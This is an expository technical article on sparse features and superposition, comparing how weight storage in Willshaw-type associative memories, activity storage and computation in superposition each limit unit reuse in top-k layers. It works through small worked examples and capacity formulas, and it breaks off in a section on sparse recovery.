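# Storing sparse features and computing on them: how far each limits the reuse of units in top-k layers

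## Sparse features, shared units and what each capacity counts

A layer of an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has units if only a few of those properties are present at any one time. Each unit then helps to represent many properties. Researchers have studied the limits of this sharing in two ways. For several decades, researchers studying associative memory have counted the patterns a network can store and recall. A second line of research grew out of attempts to interpret trained networks, and since 2024 it has also included counts of the new properties a layer can compute on shared units. The limits found by the two lines of research differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

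### Units, features and codes

A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. Each output number is the activation of one unit, or neuron, and the whole list is the activation vector. The number of units, n, is the layer's width.

A feature is a property of the input that is present or absent, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three more careful definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which popularized the subject among interpretability researchers, but did not commit firmly to any. Theorems about capacity mostly avoid defining the term and take a list of m features as given. The features are sparse, meaning that only s of them are active on any one input, where s is small compared with m. In *Towards a mathematical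 theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) order the quantities from smallest to largest as active features, neurons, features, and possible combinations of active features, with each far smaller than the next.

A feature's code is how the layer represents it. In the simplest case, the code is a set of *a* units that turn on when the feature is active. More generally, it is a direction in the space of activation vectors, and when several features are active, their codes add up. A readout is a set of weights and a threshold that recovers a feature, or some function of several features, from the activation vector. If codes overlap, the readout for one feature also picks up unwanted contributions from other active features, called interference. Superposition is the use of overlapping codes to represent more features than the layer has units.

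A top-k layer computes its activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) traces the idea to networks of the 1980s that selected the largest of N numbers, and later the K largest. The version in *How Can We Be So Dense?* (2019) boosts rarely selected units when choosing which to keep, which spreads activity more evenly. Most of the theory of computing on shared units concerns ReLU layers, which set negative activations to zero but don't limit how many units stay active, so its theorems do not automatically apply to top-k layers.

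### Six units, fifteen features

If a layer has six units, each either on or off, and every feature has a code of two units, the layer has codes for 15 features, one for each pair from {1,2} to {5,6}. Each unit belongs to five of these codes. The average number of codes a unit belongs to is called the unit reuse. For m features with codes of a units in a layer of n units, it equals ma/n, which here is 15 × 2 / 6 = 5. With one unit per feature, the reuse is 1 and the same layer has codes for only six features.

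The readout averages a feature's two units and counts the feature as present if the average exceeds 3/4. Suppose only {1,2} is active. Its own score is 1, the eight features that share one unit with it, such as {1,3}, score 1/2, and the remaining six score 0. The threshold classifies all 15 features correctly, even though eight of the scores are off by 1/2. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) draws this distinction in general. When features outnumber units, a linear readout can never reproduce all the feature values exactly, but a threshold can still identify exactly which features are present.

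When features {1,2} and {3,4} are active together, units 1 to 4 are on and the readout marks six features as present. Four of these, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, are not in the input, but the readout cannot distinguish them from the two that are.

Activating features {1,2} and {3,4} turns on units 1 to 4, and so does activating {1,3} and {2,4}, or {1,4} and {2,3}. These three inputs produce the same vector, so no later layer can tell them apart from that vector alone. Elhage and colleagues describe the same failure for features stored as directions, where several reconstructions fit one activation vector if too many features are active. Every assignment of codes makes some inputs collide, because there are 121 ways to have at most two of 15 features active and six on-off units have only 64 states. Graded units remove some collisions. If unit 1 takes the value 2 when two active codes use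 it, then {1,2} with {1,3} gives a vector that no other pair of features produces. But the 45 pairs of features with no unit in common still collide in groups of three.

Such a code is usable only when the bad inputs are rare. If each of the 15 features is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on just under 1% of inputs, and the code is nearly harmless. It becomes useless if each feature is active on 10% of inputs, because two or more then coincide on about 45%.

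Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a version that uses directions instead of sets of units. They represent red, green and blue by three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red and a medium salmon are then represented by the same point. If a colour may mix at most two of the three, each point again corresponds to only one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

### A neuron that responds to several features

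Researchers often find neurons in trained networks that respond to unrelated things, and they call these neurons polysemantic. Chan (2024), in *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to automatically label about 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance for only 5,203 of them. Not every polysemantic neuron is a case of superposition.

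*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a two-unit layer to show that units can respond to several features without superposition. The example starts with one feature on each unit, coded as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rotates both directions by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so reading along one picks up nothing from the other. Rotating back restores one feature per unit. Chan points out that no such rotation exists in true superposition, because there are more than n features to place and n units have only n perpendicular directions.

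The formula for unit reuse gives 2 for the rotated code (two features, each using both of the two units), so high reuse does not by itself establish superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by two conditions that don't refer to neurons. Every feature's direction must overlap with that of another feature in the set, and a single decoder must recover all the features to a stated accuracy. The rotated code fails the overlap condition. The six-unit code meets it, but whether it also meets the recovery condition depends on how often features coincide. A set with no more features than the width can also satisfy this definition, so requiring m to exceed n is an additional condition.

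Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues review work in which random initialisation placed several features on the same neuron even though the layer had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Rotating a code does no harm as long as everything downstream is linear, but a top-k layer acts on individual units, keeping only the k largest activations. With k = 1, the rotated code (0.71, 0.71) loses one of its two entries and no longer points in the right direction. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer of this kind has a privileged basis, meaning that its nonlinearity makes the unit axes special. Asking how many codes a unit belongs to therefore makes sense in a top-k layer, but much less sense in a purely linear one.

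### Three counts that share the name "capacity"

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that papers on superposition discuss as capacity, from the ratio of features to dimensions up to the number of functions a network can compute. They omit the oldest count, the number of patterns an associative memory can hold. Three counts matter for the reuse of units: patterns recorded in weights, features held in one activation vector, and features that the weights compute.

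Weight storage records patterns in the connections between units. *A Massively Parallel Associative Memory Based on Sparse Neural Networks* (2013) describes how storing a pattern modifies the connections, and how a later probe, possibly a damaged copy of the pattern, retrieves the stored version. The Willshaw model is about the simplest such memory. Its connections are 0 or 1, and *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) explains that each one records only whether its units occurred together in at least one stored pattern.

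The same six units can serve as a memory of this kind, with 15 possible connections. Storing the patterns {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {1,5,6} turns on nine of them. If units 1 and 2 are the cue, the memory correctly completes {1,2,3}, because only unit 3 is connected to both. If units 1 and 3 are the cue, units 2 and 5 are both connected to them. Unit 5 is an error, which occurs because the three stored patterns together turned on every connection within {1,3,5}, even though that pattern was never stored.

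Each new pattern uses up connections in this way. *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (2017) points out that a few dense patterns would turn on nearly all of them, and a cue could then no longer distinguish one stored pattern from another. The weights are therefore the limiting resource. With about log n active units per pattern, the capacity is of order n²/(log n)², according to *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (2015).

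Activity storage is the set of features held in a single activation vector at one moment, until the next input overwrites it. It uses up units and, in a top-k layer, active units. With k = 4, the six-unit layer can keep two features with separate codes fully on. Adding a third separate code would require all six units to be active, so the layer would drop two of them. The number of features that could be active, m, is easy to confuse with the number that are active, s. The six-unit layer handled m = 15 possible features but failed when s = 2 of them were active.

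The remaining capacity counts the features that the weights compute. From "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog", a layer might compute whether both hold, which is the AND of the two. Theorists favour this operation because it is simple but still requires features to interact. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the universal AND, in which the AND of every pair of input features must be readable from the layer, so 15 features require 105 outputs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies the chosen AND, in which the layer has to compute the AND only for a specified list of m' pairs. Encoding which list was specified uses up weights, and Adler and Shavit derive a limit of order n²/log n computed features for a layer of n units.

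The universal AND has only one possible list, fixed in advance, so its weights do not need to encode which list to use. An argument that counts possible lists therefore does not apply to it, and a limit on one task cannot simply be used as a limit on the other.

The six-unit layer also shows that storing features does not guarantee that a later layer can compute with them. The two-unit codes can store one feature at a time, but they collide when two features are active together, which is the only case in which an AND is true. For example, {1,2} and {3,4} together produce the same vector as {1,3} and {2,4}. A layer that receives units 1 to 4 therefore cannot distinguish these pairs, so the code cannot be used to compute an AND.

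### Symbols

The literature has no common notation, and the letters k, m and d cause the most confusion. From here on, k is always a number of active units, either those a top-k layer keeps or those that are on in a stored pattern. Ivanitskiy et al. and Shi et al. use k for the number of active features, while Hänni et al. use it to index a feature.

| | Units | Features | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
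| Convention from here on | n | m | s |
| Hänni and colleagues | d | m | s |
| Adler and Shavit | n | m | v |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | d | n | k |
| Shi and colleagues | m | d | k |
| Prieto and colleagues | m | d | – |
| Borobia and colleagues | d | F | s |

The number of computed features is m', as in Adler and Shavit, and the number of patterns stored in the weights is M.

### Which count limits reuse first

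A stored pattern, an active feature and a computed AND are different objects, so comparing the raw capacities tells us little. We can compare them on a common scale using unit reuse, the average number of codes or patterns that a unit belongs to, which is ma/n for features and Mk/n for stored patterns. Adding codes or patterns to a layer raises reuse until the connections saturate, the active features become impossible to tell apart, or the weights cannot hold enough information to specify what to compute.

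Weight storage and the chosen AND both depend on the same roughly n² weights, and the limits for both grow almost as fast as n². Activity storage depends instead on the n units and the k that stay on. Computation therefore need not fail first, even though it demands more of a layer than holding features does. To find which of the three counts first limits the reuse of units in a top-k layer, we have to derive each limit and translate it into reuse. We begin with weight storage, the oldest of the three.

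## How many sparse patterns the weights can store and retrieve

In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) looked for a better model of associative memory than the hologram. The Willshaw network has n input units, n output units and a weight of 0 or 1 from every input to every output, for n² weights in total. It stores pairs of patterns, and when given the first pattern of a pair as a cue, it should turn on the units of the second. The second pattern need not resemble the first, so recall is already a simple form of computation.

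### Storing a pair and recalling it

A small example has six input units, numbered 1 to 6, and six output units, lettered A to F, with two active units in every input and output pattern. All 36 weights start at 0. Storing the pair {1,2} → {A,B} sets every weight from an active input to an active output (1A, 1B, 2A and 2B) to 1. Storing {2,3} → {C,D} sets 2C, 2D, 3C and 3D to 1. A weight that is already 1 stays at 1.

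To recall the partner of {1,2}, each output unit adds up its weights from inputs 1 and 2. A and B get 2, C and D get 1 (from input 2), and E and F get 0. If the threshold is 2, the number of active units in the cue, only A and B turn on, and the recall is correct.

Storing a third pair, {1,4} → {C,E}, causes an error when the input is {1,2}, because it switches on the weight from input 1 to unit C. Unit C now gets 1 from input 1 and 1 from input 2, so it comes on together with A and B. No stored pair links {1,2} to C, but two unrelated pairs each supplied one of the connections.

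With an undamaged cue, the only possible error is that wrong units come on. Storing a pair sets the weight from every cue unit to every correct output unit to 1, and storing later pairs never removes these weights. The correct units therefore always come on, and the capacity depends on how many wrong units come on with them.

### How full the weights can get

Suppose that every pattern has k active units chosen at random from n. In any one pair, a given input unit is active with probability k/n, and so is a given output unit, so the pair switches on the weight between them with probability k²/n². The weight stays off through all M pairs with probability (1 − k²/n²)^M. The fraction of weights switched on is therefore

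p = 1 − (1 − k²/n²)^M ≈ 1 − e^(−Mk²/n²).

Sacramento and Wichert (2012), in *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory*, solve this for the number of patterns:

M ≈ −(n/k)² ln(1 − p).

With half of the weights on, M ≈ ln 2 · (n/k)², or about 0.69 (n/k)².

A wrong output unit comes on only if all k of its weights from the cue are on. If the weights were independent, this would happen with probability p^k, and an average recall would turn on (n − k)p^k wrong units. *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory* (Sacouto and Wichert, 2023) sets the acceptable limit at one wrong unit. At half filling, that requires 2^k to be about n, so k should be close to log₂ n. The paper's formula for the best k is log₂ n − 2. The difference stops mattering in very large networks, but it is noticeable at n = 10,000, where 11 active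 units would leave 4.9 wrong units per recall at half filling and 13 would leave 1.2.

Half filling is the best choice if the aim is to store as much information as possible. A pattern of k units carries log₂ of the number of ways to choose k units from n, which is roughly k log₂ n bits in a large network. Allowing one wrong unit per recall fixes k at ln n / ln(1/p). Multiplying the bits per pattern by M and dividing by the n² weights then gives

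bits per weight ≈ ln(p) · ln(1 − p) / ln 2.

The capacity per weight is the same for p and 1 − p, and it peaks at ln 2, or 0.69 bits, when p = 1/2. When 10% or 90% of the weights are filled, it is only 0.35 bits. Capacity is lower below p = 1/2 because the memory still has room for more patterns, and lower above it because each pattern needs many more active units to keep wrong units off, and larger patterns fill the weights faster.

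Unit reuse also peaks at half filling. Substituting the same k into Mk/n gives (n/ln n) · ln(p) · ln(1 − p), which is about 0.48 n/ln n at half filling. So the number of patterns a unit can belong to grows almost in proportion to the layer's width.

Palm's *On associative memory* (1980) gave the classical analysis of this network. Amari's *Characteristics of Sparsely Encoded Associative Memory* (1989) credits Palm with showing that the network's capacity increases drastically when the patterns are sparse. According to Sacramento and Wichert, Palm gave every pattern exactly k active units and, like Willshaw and colleagues, treated the weights that are on as scattered independently. This approximation is good as long as k grows more slowly than n.

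The derivation also assumes that all units are used equally often, which is rarely true of real data. Sacouto and Wichert plotted how often each pixel is active in two standard image collections, and found that the pixels are neither sparse nor evenly used. *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* describes how storing such data directly leaves many connections unchanged and overloads others. Sacouto and Wichert therefore built an encoder in which units compete within groups, with one winner per group and a penalty for units that win too often. In their experiments, patterns from this encoder performed nearly as well as random ones. The capacities derived here are for random patterns, so they apply to a real network only if something spreads its activity across units in this way.

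### A memory with 10,000 units

With n = 10,000 and k = 13, close to log₂ n ≈ 13.3, filling half the weights allows ln 2 × (10,000/13)² ≈ 410,000 pairs. Each unit belongs to 410,000 × 13 / 10,000 ≈ 530 patterns. A recall turns on the 13 correct units and, on average, 9,987/2¹³ ≈ 1.2 wrong ones.

At an average of 1.2 wrong units per recall, most recalls contain at least one. If wrong units come on independently, the chance that none does is e^(−1.2), or about 30%. The true average is slightly higher, because some units belong to more patterns than others by chance and so have more weights on. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* includes a correction for this in one of its proofs, which at these values adds about 7% and brings the average to 1.3 wrong units.

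The figure of 0.69 bits per weight hides the problem, because the damage is small when measured in bits. A 13-unit pattern carries about 140 bits, and picking the 13 correct units out of the 14 or so that came on takes only about four more. A memory can therefore be close to its information capacity while it gets most patterns slightly wrong. (It is also some way from the limit at this size. The 410,000 patterns carry 0.57 bits per weight, since k log₂ n overstates the content of a pattern unless n is enormous.)

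Storing fewer patterns restores exact recall. The following figures come from the formulas above, with k = 13 throughout.

| Pairs stored | Unit reuse | Weights on | Wrong units per recall | Recalls without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 169 | 20% | 0.00001 | nearly all |
| 250,000 | 325 | 34% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 410,000 | 533 | 50% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 600,000 | 780 | 64% | 29 | almost none |

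Cutting the load from 410,000 to 250,000 pairs raises exact recall from 30% to 99%. At 130,000, recalling every stored pair once would produce about one wrong unit in total. Raising the load to 600,000 pairs makes wrong units outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. The reuse of 530 is therefore close to the point where this memory collapses, and a designer who wants exact recall would choose a reuse of roughly 200 to 300.

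Storing the most patterns requires smaller patterns than storing the most bits or reusing units the most. If one wrong unit per recall is acceptable, patterns of five active units allow about 690,000 pairs, more than patterns of thirteen do. But each five-unit pattern carries fewer than 60 bits, and the unit reuse falls to 345.

The comparison with dense patterns also depends on whether we measure the number of patterns stored or the reuse of each unit. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* gives n/(2 ln n) as the capacity of the standard Hopfield network, an associative memory whose patterns have about half of their units active. For 10,000 units this is 543 patterns, and the sparse memory holds roughly 750 times as many. However, each unit in the Hopfield network is active in half of its patterns, so its reuse is about 270, only a factor of two below the sparse memory's 530.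 A network can store far more sparse patterns than dense ones, mostly because each sparse pattern uses fewer units.

### When a pattern recalls itself

If each pattern is paired with itself, the input and output units are the same n units. The weight from unit i to unit j then equals the weight from j to i, so only about half of the n² weights are distinct.

*Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* gives capacities of 0.69, 0.35 and 0.17 bits per weight for this case. The highest is the load at which a stored pattern still reproduces itself when used as the cue. Nobody could extract that much information, because the cue already contains the pattern. The n² entries include only n²/2 distinct binary weights, so they can hold at most 0.5 bits per entry, which is less than 0.69.

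The 0.35 figure is the information someone could extract without any cue by testing every possible set of k units and accepting those in which all units are connected to each other. A set that was never stored is rejected if any of its roughly k²/2 connections is missing, but there are nearly n^k sets to test. At half filling, false acceptances stay rare only if k is at least about 2 log₂ n, twice the size that suits pairs. Doubling k divides the number of patterns by four and doubles the bits in each pattern, so the total information is half of 0.69, or about 0.35. Exhaustive testing is far too slow for a practical memory.

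Completing a damaged cue is practical, and its limit is 0.17 bits per weight. If half the units of a pattern are missing, the remaining k/2 units have to exclude all the wrong ones by themselves. This again requires k to be about 2 log₂ n and again divides the number of patterns by four. This time each recall supplies only the missing half of a pattern, so the total is a quarter of 0.69. Erasing more or less than half gives a lower total. Experiments reviewed in the same survey reached 0.19 in a network of 20,000 units that repeated the recall step several times. Small networks can slightly exceed the limit because the limit applies to infinitely large ones.

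The 10,000-unit memory was designed for complete cues. If it is used at half filling to recall each 13-unit pattern from only seven of its units, the number of wrong units rises from 1.2 to 9,987/2⁷, or 78. Reducing that number to one would require storing about 185,000 patterns instead of 410,000, which would lower the reuse to 240.

Recognising a pattern is much easier than recalling it. Sacramento and Wichert studied recognition, where the network only has to decide whether it has seen a pattern before. A new pattern of 13 units passes as familiar only if all 78 connections between its units are on, which has a probability of 2⁻⁷⁸ when half of all connections are on. For large networks, they find a capacity of about 2(n/k)² ln k patterns. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* proves a matching result for patterns of about ln n units. As the network grows, the chance that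 a random pattern passes as stored tends to zero if the network stores fewer than 2(n/ln n)² ln ln n patterns, and to one if it stores more.

Under the independence approximation, the 10,000-unit memory could store 2.8 million patterns before a random 13-unit pattern had an even chance of being mistaken for a stored one. Each unit would then belong to more than 3,600 patterns. Recalling a pattern at that load would activate about 8,900 wrong units. The same weights therefore allow much more reuse of units when the network only has to recognize patterns than when it has to recall them.

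### Fixed thresholds and winner-take-all

There are two ways to choose which units come on. A fixed threshold turns on every unit whose sum reaches a set value, while a winner-take-all rule turns on the units with the highest sums. If all patterns have k units and the cue is undamaged, both rules turn on the same units, because the correct units reach a sum of k, which is both the highest possible sum and the best threshold.

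The theorems in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* cover patterns of varying size. Each unit joins each pattern independently with probability ln n / n, so a pattern has ln n active units on average. The cue is a stored pattern, recall takes a single step, and the number of stored patterns is M = α(n/ln n)², with α constant. For a threshold of γ ln n, with a suitable γ below 1, the paper proves that any given pattern reproduces itself with probability tending to one if α is below e⁻², about 0.14. It also proves that recall fails if α is above −ln(1 − 1/e), about 0.46. The theorem doesn't settle what happens between these two values, and the paper notes that its lower bound underestimates the true capacity.

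For winner-take-all the two bounds meet, so recall succeeds when α is below 0.46 and fails when it is above. The threshold comes from the same calculation as half filling. With patterns of ln n units, the expected number of wrong units is one when the fraction of weights filled, p, is 1/e, or about 37%. Substituting this p into M ≈ −(n/k)² ln(1 − p) gives the constant 0.46.

Winner-take-all has an advantage over a fixed threshold because pattern sizes vary. A fixed threshold has to be low enough for the smaller patterns, so when the cue is a larger pattern, a wrong unit can reach the threshold without a connection to every unit in the cue. Winner-take-all in effect sets the threshold for each cue to the number of units active in it.

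Recall also works with damaged cues. If a fraction ρ of the cue's active units is missing, recall succeeds for α below −ln(1 − e^(−1/(1−ρ))) and fails above it. This limit on α is 0.46 for a complete cue, 0.31 with a quarter of the units missing, 0.15 with half missing and 0.02 with three quarters missing. Damage lowers the limit on α, but the capacity still grows as (n/ln n)².

These theorems concern one pattern chosen in advance, and in this setting they could not hold for all stored patterns at once. A pattern whose units are activated independently has no active units with probability about 1/n, and such an empty pattern cannot be recalled. At n = 10,000 and α = 0.46, the memory holds about 540,000 patterns, and around 54 of them would be empty.

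In Amari's version of the memory, the weight between two units is the number of stored patterns that contain both, whereas a binary weight records only whether any pattern does. He analysed patterns with exactly ln n active units and expected much worse performance if the sizes varied. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* proves otherwise, with the same two bounds on α as for the binary memory with a fixed threshold. This gives a rigorous proof of the (n/ln n)² growth that Amari had derived less strictly. The counts do not seem worthwhile, however. In simulations with 2,048 units, patterns of eight active units and cues missing four of the eight, binary weights did better than counts.

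The simulations also compared the rules for choosing units, with 100,000 trials for each data point. Rules that adjusted the threshold at every step made fewer errors than fixed thresholds. But adjusting the threshold can prevent the network from settling, whereas a fixed threshold always lets it settle. In one of the paper's examples, unit 1 has connections to units 2, 3 and 4, which have none to each other. A cue of unit 1 alone turns on units 1 to 4. At the next step only unit 1 is connected to all four, so the others switch off, and the network alternates between the two states forever. If only units with the highest sum come on, recall succeeds at the first step or not at all. Lowering the cutoff to the k-th highest sum, so that at least k units come on, lets later steps correct earlier errors.

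Winner-take-all can discard units that are weaker than the correct ones, but it does not remove the 1.2 wrong units from the 10,000-unit memory. Those units are connected to the entire cue, so they tie with the correct ones at a sum of 13. A strict top-k rule would have to pick 13 of the tied units at random. With one wrong unit among 14, that pick is correct one time in 14, so the share of exact recalls would rise only from about 30% to 32%.

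### Weights between three or more units

All of these memories have weights between pairs of units. Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, give the Willshaw memory a weight for every group of r units. The weight is 1 if all r units were active in at least one stored pattern. With r = 3, a unit comes on if there are enough pairs of active units for which the weight of the group they form with it is 1.

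For fixed r, Löwe and Vermet prove that such a network can store on the order of (n/ln n)^r patterns of about ln n units each. The argument for pairs extends to groups of r units and explains this number. A random pattern contains a given group with probability (k/n)^r, so about (n/k)^r patterns switch on a fixed fraction of the weights. The theorem guarantees that a given stored pattern remains unchanged after one recall step with probability tending to one. It does not cover damaged cues or guarantee that all stored patterns are stable at once, and it gives no upper limit on capacity.

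The number of weights grows even faster than the number of patterns. A network of n units has about n^r/r! groups of r units. The figures below are for 10,000 units, with one bit for each group.

| Units per weight | Weights | Memory for the weights | (n/ln n)^r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 million | 6 megabytes | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 170 billion | 21 gigabytes | 1.3 billion |
| 4 | 420 trillion | 52 terabytes | 1.4 trillion |

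The last column shows only how the capacity scales. The number of patterns is this value times a constant, which Löwe and Vermet prove exists for each r but do not calculate. Moving from pairs to triples multiplies this scale by about 1,100 and the number of weights by about 3,300, so by this measure the larger memory stores fewer patterns per weight. This could result from the proof or from the choice of ln n active units, since without an upper limit nobody knows how much more the network could hold.

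In *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM*, Keeler had already reached a similar conclusion about Hopfield-type networks and sparse distributed memory, another kind of associative memory. Under his approximations, the total information stored is proportional to the number of connections, and the ratio does not depend on how many units each connection joins. Higher-order memories therefore have more capacity because they have more weights.

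Löwe and Vermet also let r grow with the network, as κ ln n for some κ between 0 and 1. The number of patterns then grows faster than any fixed power of n, with a leading exponent of κ(ln² n − ln n · ln ln n). The number of weights, found by counting the groups of κ ln n units, has the same leading exponent, so the extra patterns again come with a comparable increase in weights.

Higher-order weights would also raise the reuse of units. With one weight for each triple of units, reuse scales as (n/ln n)², compared with n/ln n for pairs. At 10,000 units, these factors are about 1.2 million and 1,100, each multiplied by a constant. But each unit would take part in about 50 million weights instead of 10,000. Two ordinary layers have only one weight for each pair of units, so weight storage limits reuse to the value for pairs, about 0.48 n/ln n.

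## How many features one activation vector can hold at once

In activity storage, a layer can have codes for a very large number of features m, but only a much smaller number s can be active at once, and s depends heavily on the readout.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A layer of n units can represent far more than n directions if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their inner product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical.

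Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof using random codes. Each feature's code has n entries, each set to +1/√n or −1/√n by a coin flip. The overlap of two codes is an average of n random signs, typically about 1/√n in size. It exceeds a chosen limit μ with probability at most 2e^(−nμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of codes, so the probability that any pair exceeds the limit is below m²e^(−nμ²/2). This is less than 1 whenever m is below e^(nμ²/4), so for any such m there is a set of m codes in which no overlap exceeds μ.

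For a fixed μ, the number of codes therefore grows exponentially with the number of units. At n = 10,000, the formula gives about 70 billion codes with overlaps below 0.1, and 3 × 10⁴³ with overlaps below 0.2. With overlaps below 0.05, it gives only 518, fewer than the 10,000 perpendicular directions available. The Welch bound implies that when m is much larger than n, some pair of codes in any arrangement must overlap by at least about 1/√n, which is 0.01 in this layer.

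Small overlaps between pairs of codes can add up to a large error. If ten active features each overlap an absent feature's code by 0.1, the readout along that code gives 1, the same as if only the absent feature were present. The three colour directions at 120 degrees are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but Shi and colleagues point out that they sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active looks the same as an input with none.

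### One linear map for every input

The simplest readout takes the inner product of the activation vector with a fixed direction for each feature. Garg and colleagues ask how many units this requires to keep the error below ε on every input with at most s active features, each with a value between −1 and 1.

Their construction reads each feature along its own code. The interference is then a sum of at most s overlaps, so it stays below ε if each overlap is below ε/s. Substituting μ = ε/s into the packing formula gives a width of order s² log m / ε². The s² appears because the permitted overlap is proportional to 1/s and the required width grows as the inverse square of the overlap.

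An error below 1/2 is enough to tell a present feature from an absent one. With 10,000 units and five active features, each overlap has to stay below 0.1, and the construction guarantees codes for 70 billion features. With ten active features, each overlap has to stay below 0.05, and the number of features guaranteed drops to the 518 given by the packing formula.

Most of this width is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues prove that any choice of codes and linear readouts needs a width of at least order (s²/log s) · log(m/s). Their proof requires ε to be larger than √5 · s^(3/2)/√m, which is about 0.07 for ten active features out of a million. Shi and colleagues state the result for fixed errors below 1/2 and for s growing no faster than log m.

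The lower bound is harder to prove than the upper bound because a feature's readout can point in a different direction from its code, so an argument about overlaps between codes would not cover every arrangement. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the codes for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each readout is perpendicular to the other feature's code, so both readings are perfect. All the codes can point in almost the same direction if they share a large component perpendicular to every readout.

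The proof instead looks at an m × m matrix that lists how strongly each readout responds to each code:

1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each readout has to detect its own feature. The rank of the matrix is at most n, because everything passes through n units.
2. A theorem of Alon from 2003 shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If n is too small, every group of about m/(4s) features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/s.
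3. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, implies that there are then so many interfering pairs that at least one readout responds this strongly to 2s other features.
4. At least s of those responses have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those s features produces an error larger than ε.

If s is below √m, the same lower bound applies when features are either present or absent and the readout only compares its score with a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU does not help, because neither can reverse the order of two inputs' scores.

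The theorem requires recovery to work for every input with up to s active features, so it is consistent with an example from Shi and colleagues in which a ReLU helps a great deal. A single unit represents one feature as +1 and another as −1. Applying a ReLU to the unit's value, and another to its negative, recovers both features unless they are active together. As the features become rarer, this readout approaches perfect accuracy, while the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. For s = 2, the theorem counts the input that activates both features as a failure, no matter how seldom it occurs.

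### Where the extra factor of s comes from

With random codes, the overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel. The sum of s overlaps is typically about √(s/n), so the width only has to grow in proportion to s. In the worst case, all the active features overlap the same readout with the same sign, so the interference grows in proportion to s instead of √s, and the width has to grow in proportion to s².

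We can estimate the disturbance for a million random codes in 10,000 units by treating the overlaps between codes as draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Ten randomly chosen active features disturb the reading of an absent one by about 0.03. The ten features that overlap it most in the positive direction disturb it by about 0.45. With twelve, the disturbance is about 0.53, enough for the absent feature to cross a threshold of 1/2.

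Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for the worst case when the readout uses the codes themselves, followed by a bias and a ReLU. For each feature, the test adds up its s largest positive overlaps with other codes and the sizes of its s − 1 largest negative ones. The layer identifies the active features correctly on every input if and only if, for every feature, this total is below the squared length of the feature's code. Positive overlaps can raise the score of an absent feature and negative ones can lower the score of a present feature, so the threshold has to lie between the highest score the feature can have when absent and the lowest it can have when present.

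They apply the test to equiangular tight frames, which are sets of directions whose overlaps all have the same size, as small as the Welch bound permits. In their illustration, 50 features share 25 units and every overlap is 1/7 in size. The test passes with three active features, because 3/7 + 2/7 is below 1, but fails with four, because 4/7 + 3/7 equals 1. The input they plot has six active features, yet a threshold of 6/7 identifies all six without error. This is possible because the limit of three comes from the least favourable inputs, and the plotted input is not one of them.

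For large frames of this kind with many more features than units, the worst-case limit is about √n/2 active features. For codes with independent Gaussian entries, Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee on the order of √(n/log m) active features. When the active features are random, they guarantee on the order of n/log m if the codes spread nearly evenly over the space and the largest overlap is well below 1/log m. The overlap condition is hard to meet in layers of moderate size. With a million features, 10,000 units and a 1% chance of failure, their formula requires every overlap to be below about 0.04, but the largest overlap among random codes is about 0.07.

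Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, avoids this condition by treating the codes themselves as random. For any set of s active features chosen without looking at the codes, a noiseless linear readout keeps all errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ (2s/ε²) · ln(2m/δ).

With 10,000 units, a million features, errors below 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, this allows 65 active features. The packing argument guarantees only six, but it does so for every input. Vompa's 1% is taken over both the random choice of codes and the input, so a given set of codes may fail more often.

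Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, with up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions. As failures became rare, their rates approached a Gaussian estimate, which supports the idea that the errors come from summed random overlaps. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact width at which threshold readouts of random codes begin to work, and that width also grows as s log m.

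### Searching for the sparsest explanation

A nonlinear readout can remove the interference that a linear readout leaves in. One method finds the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what remains. Another, ℓ₁ minimization, picks the combination of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. This combination tends to have few active features.

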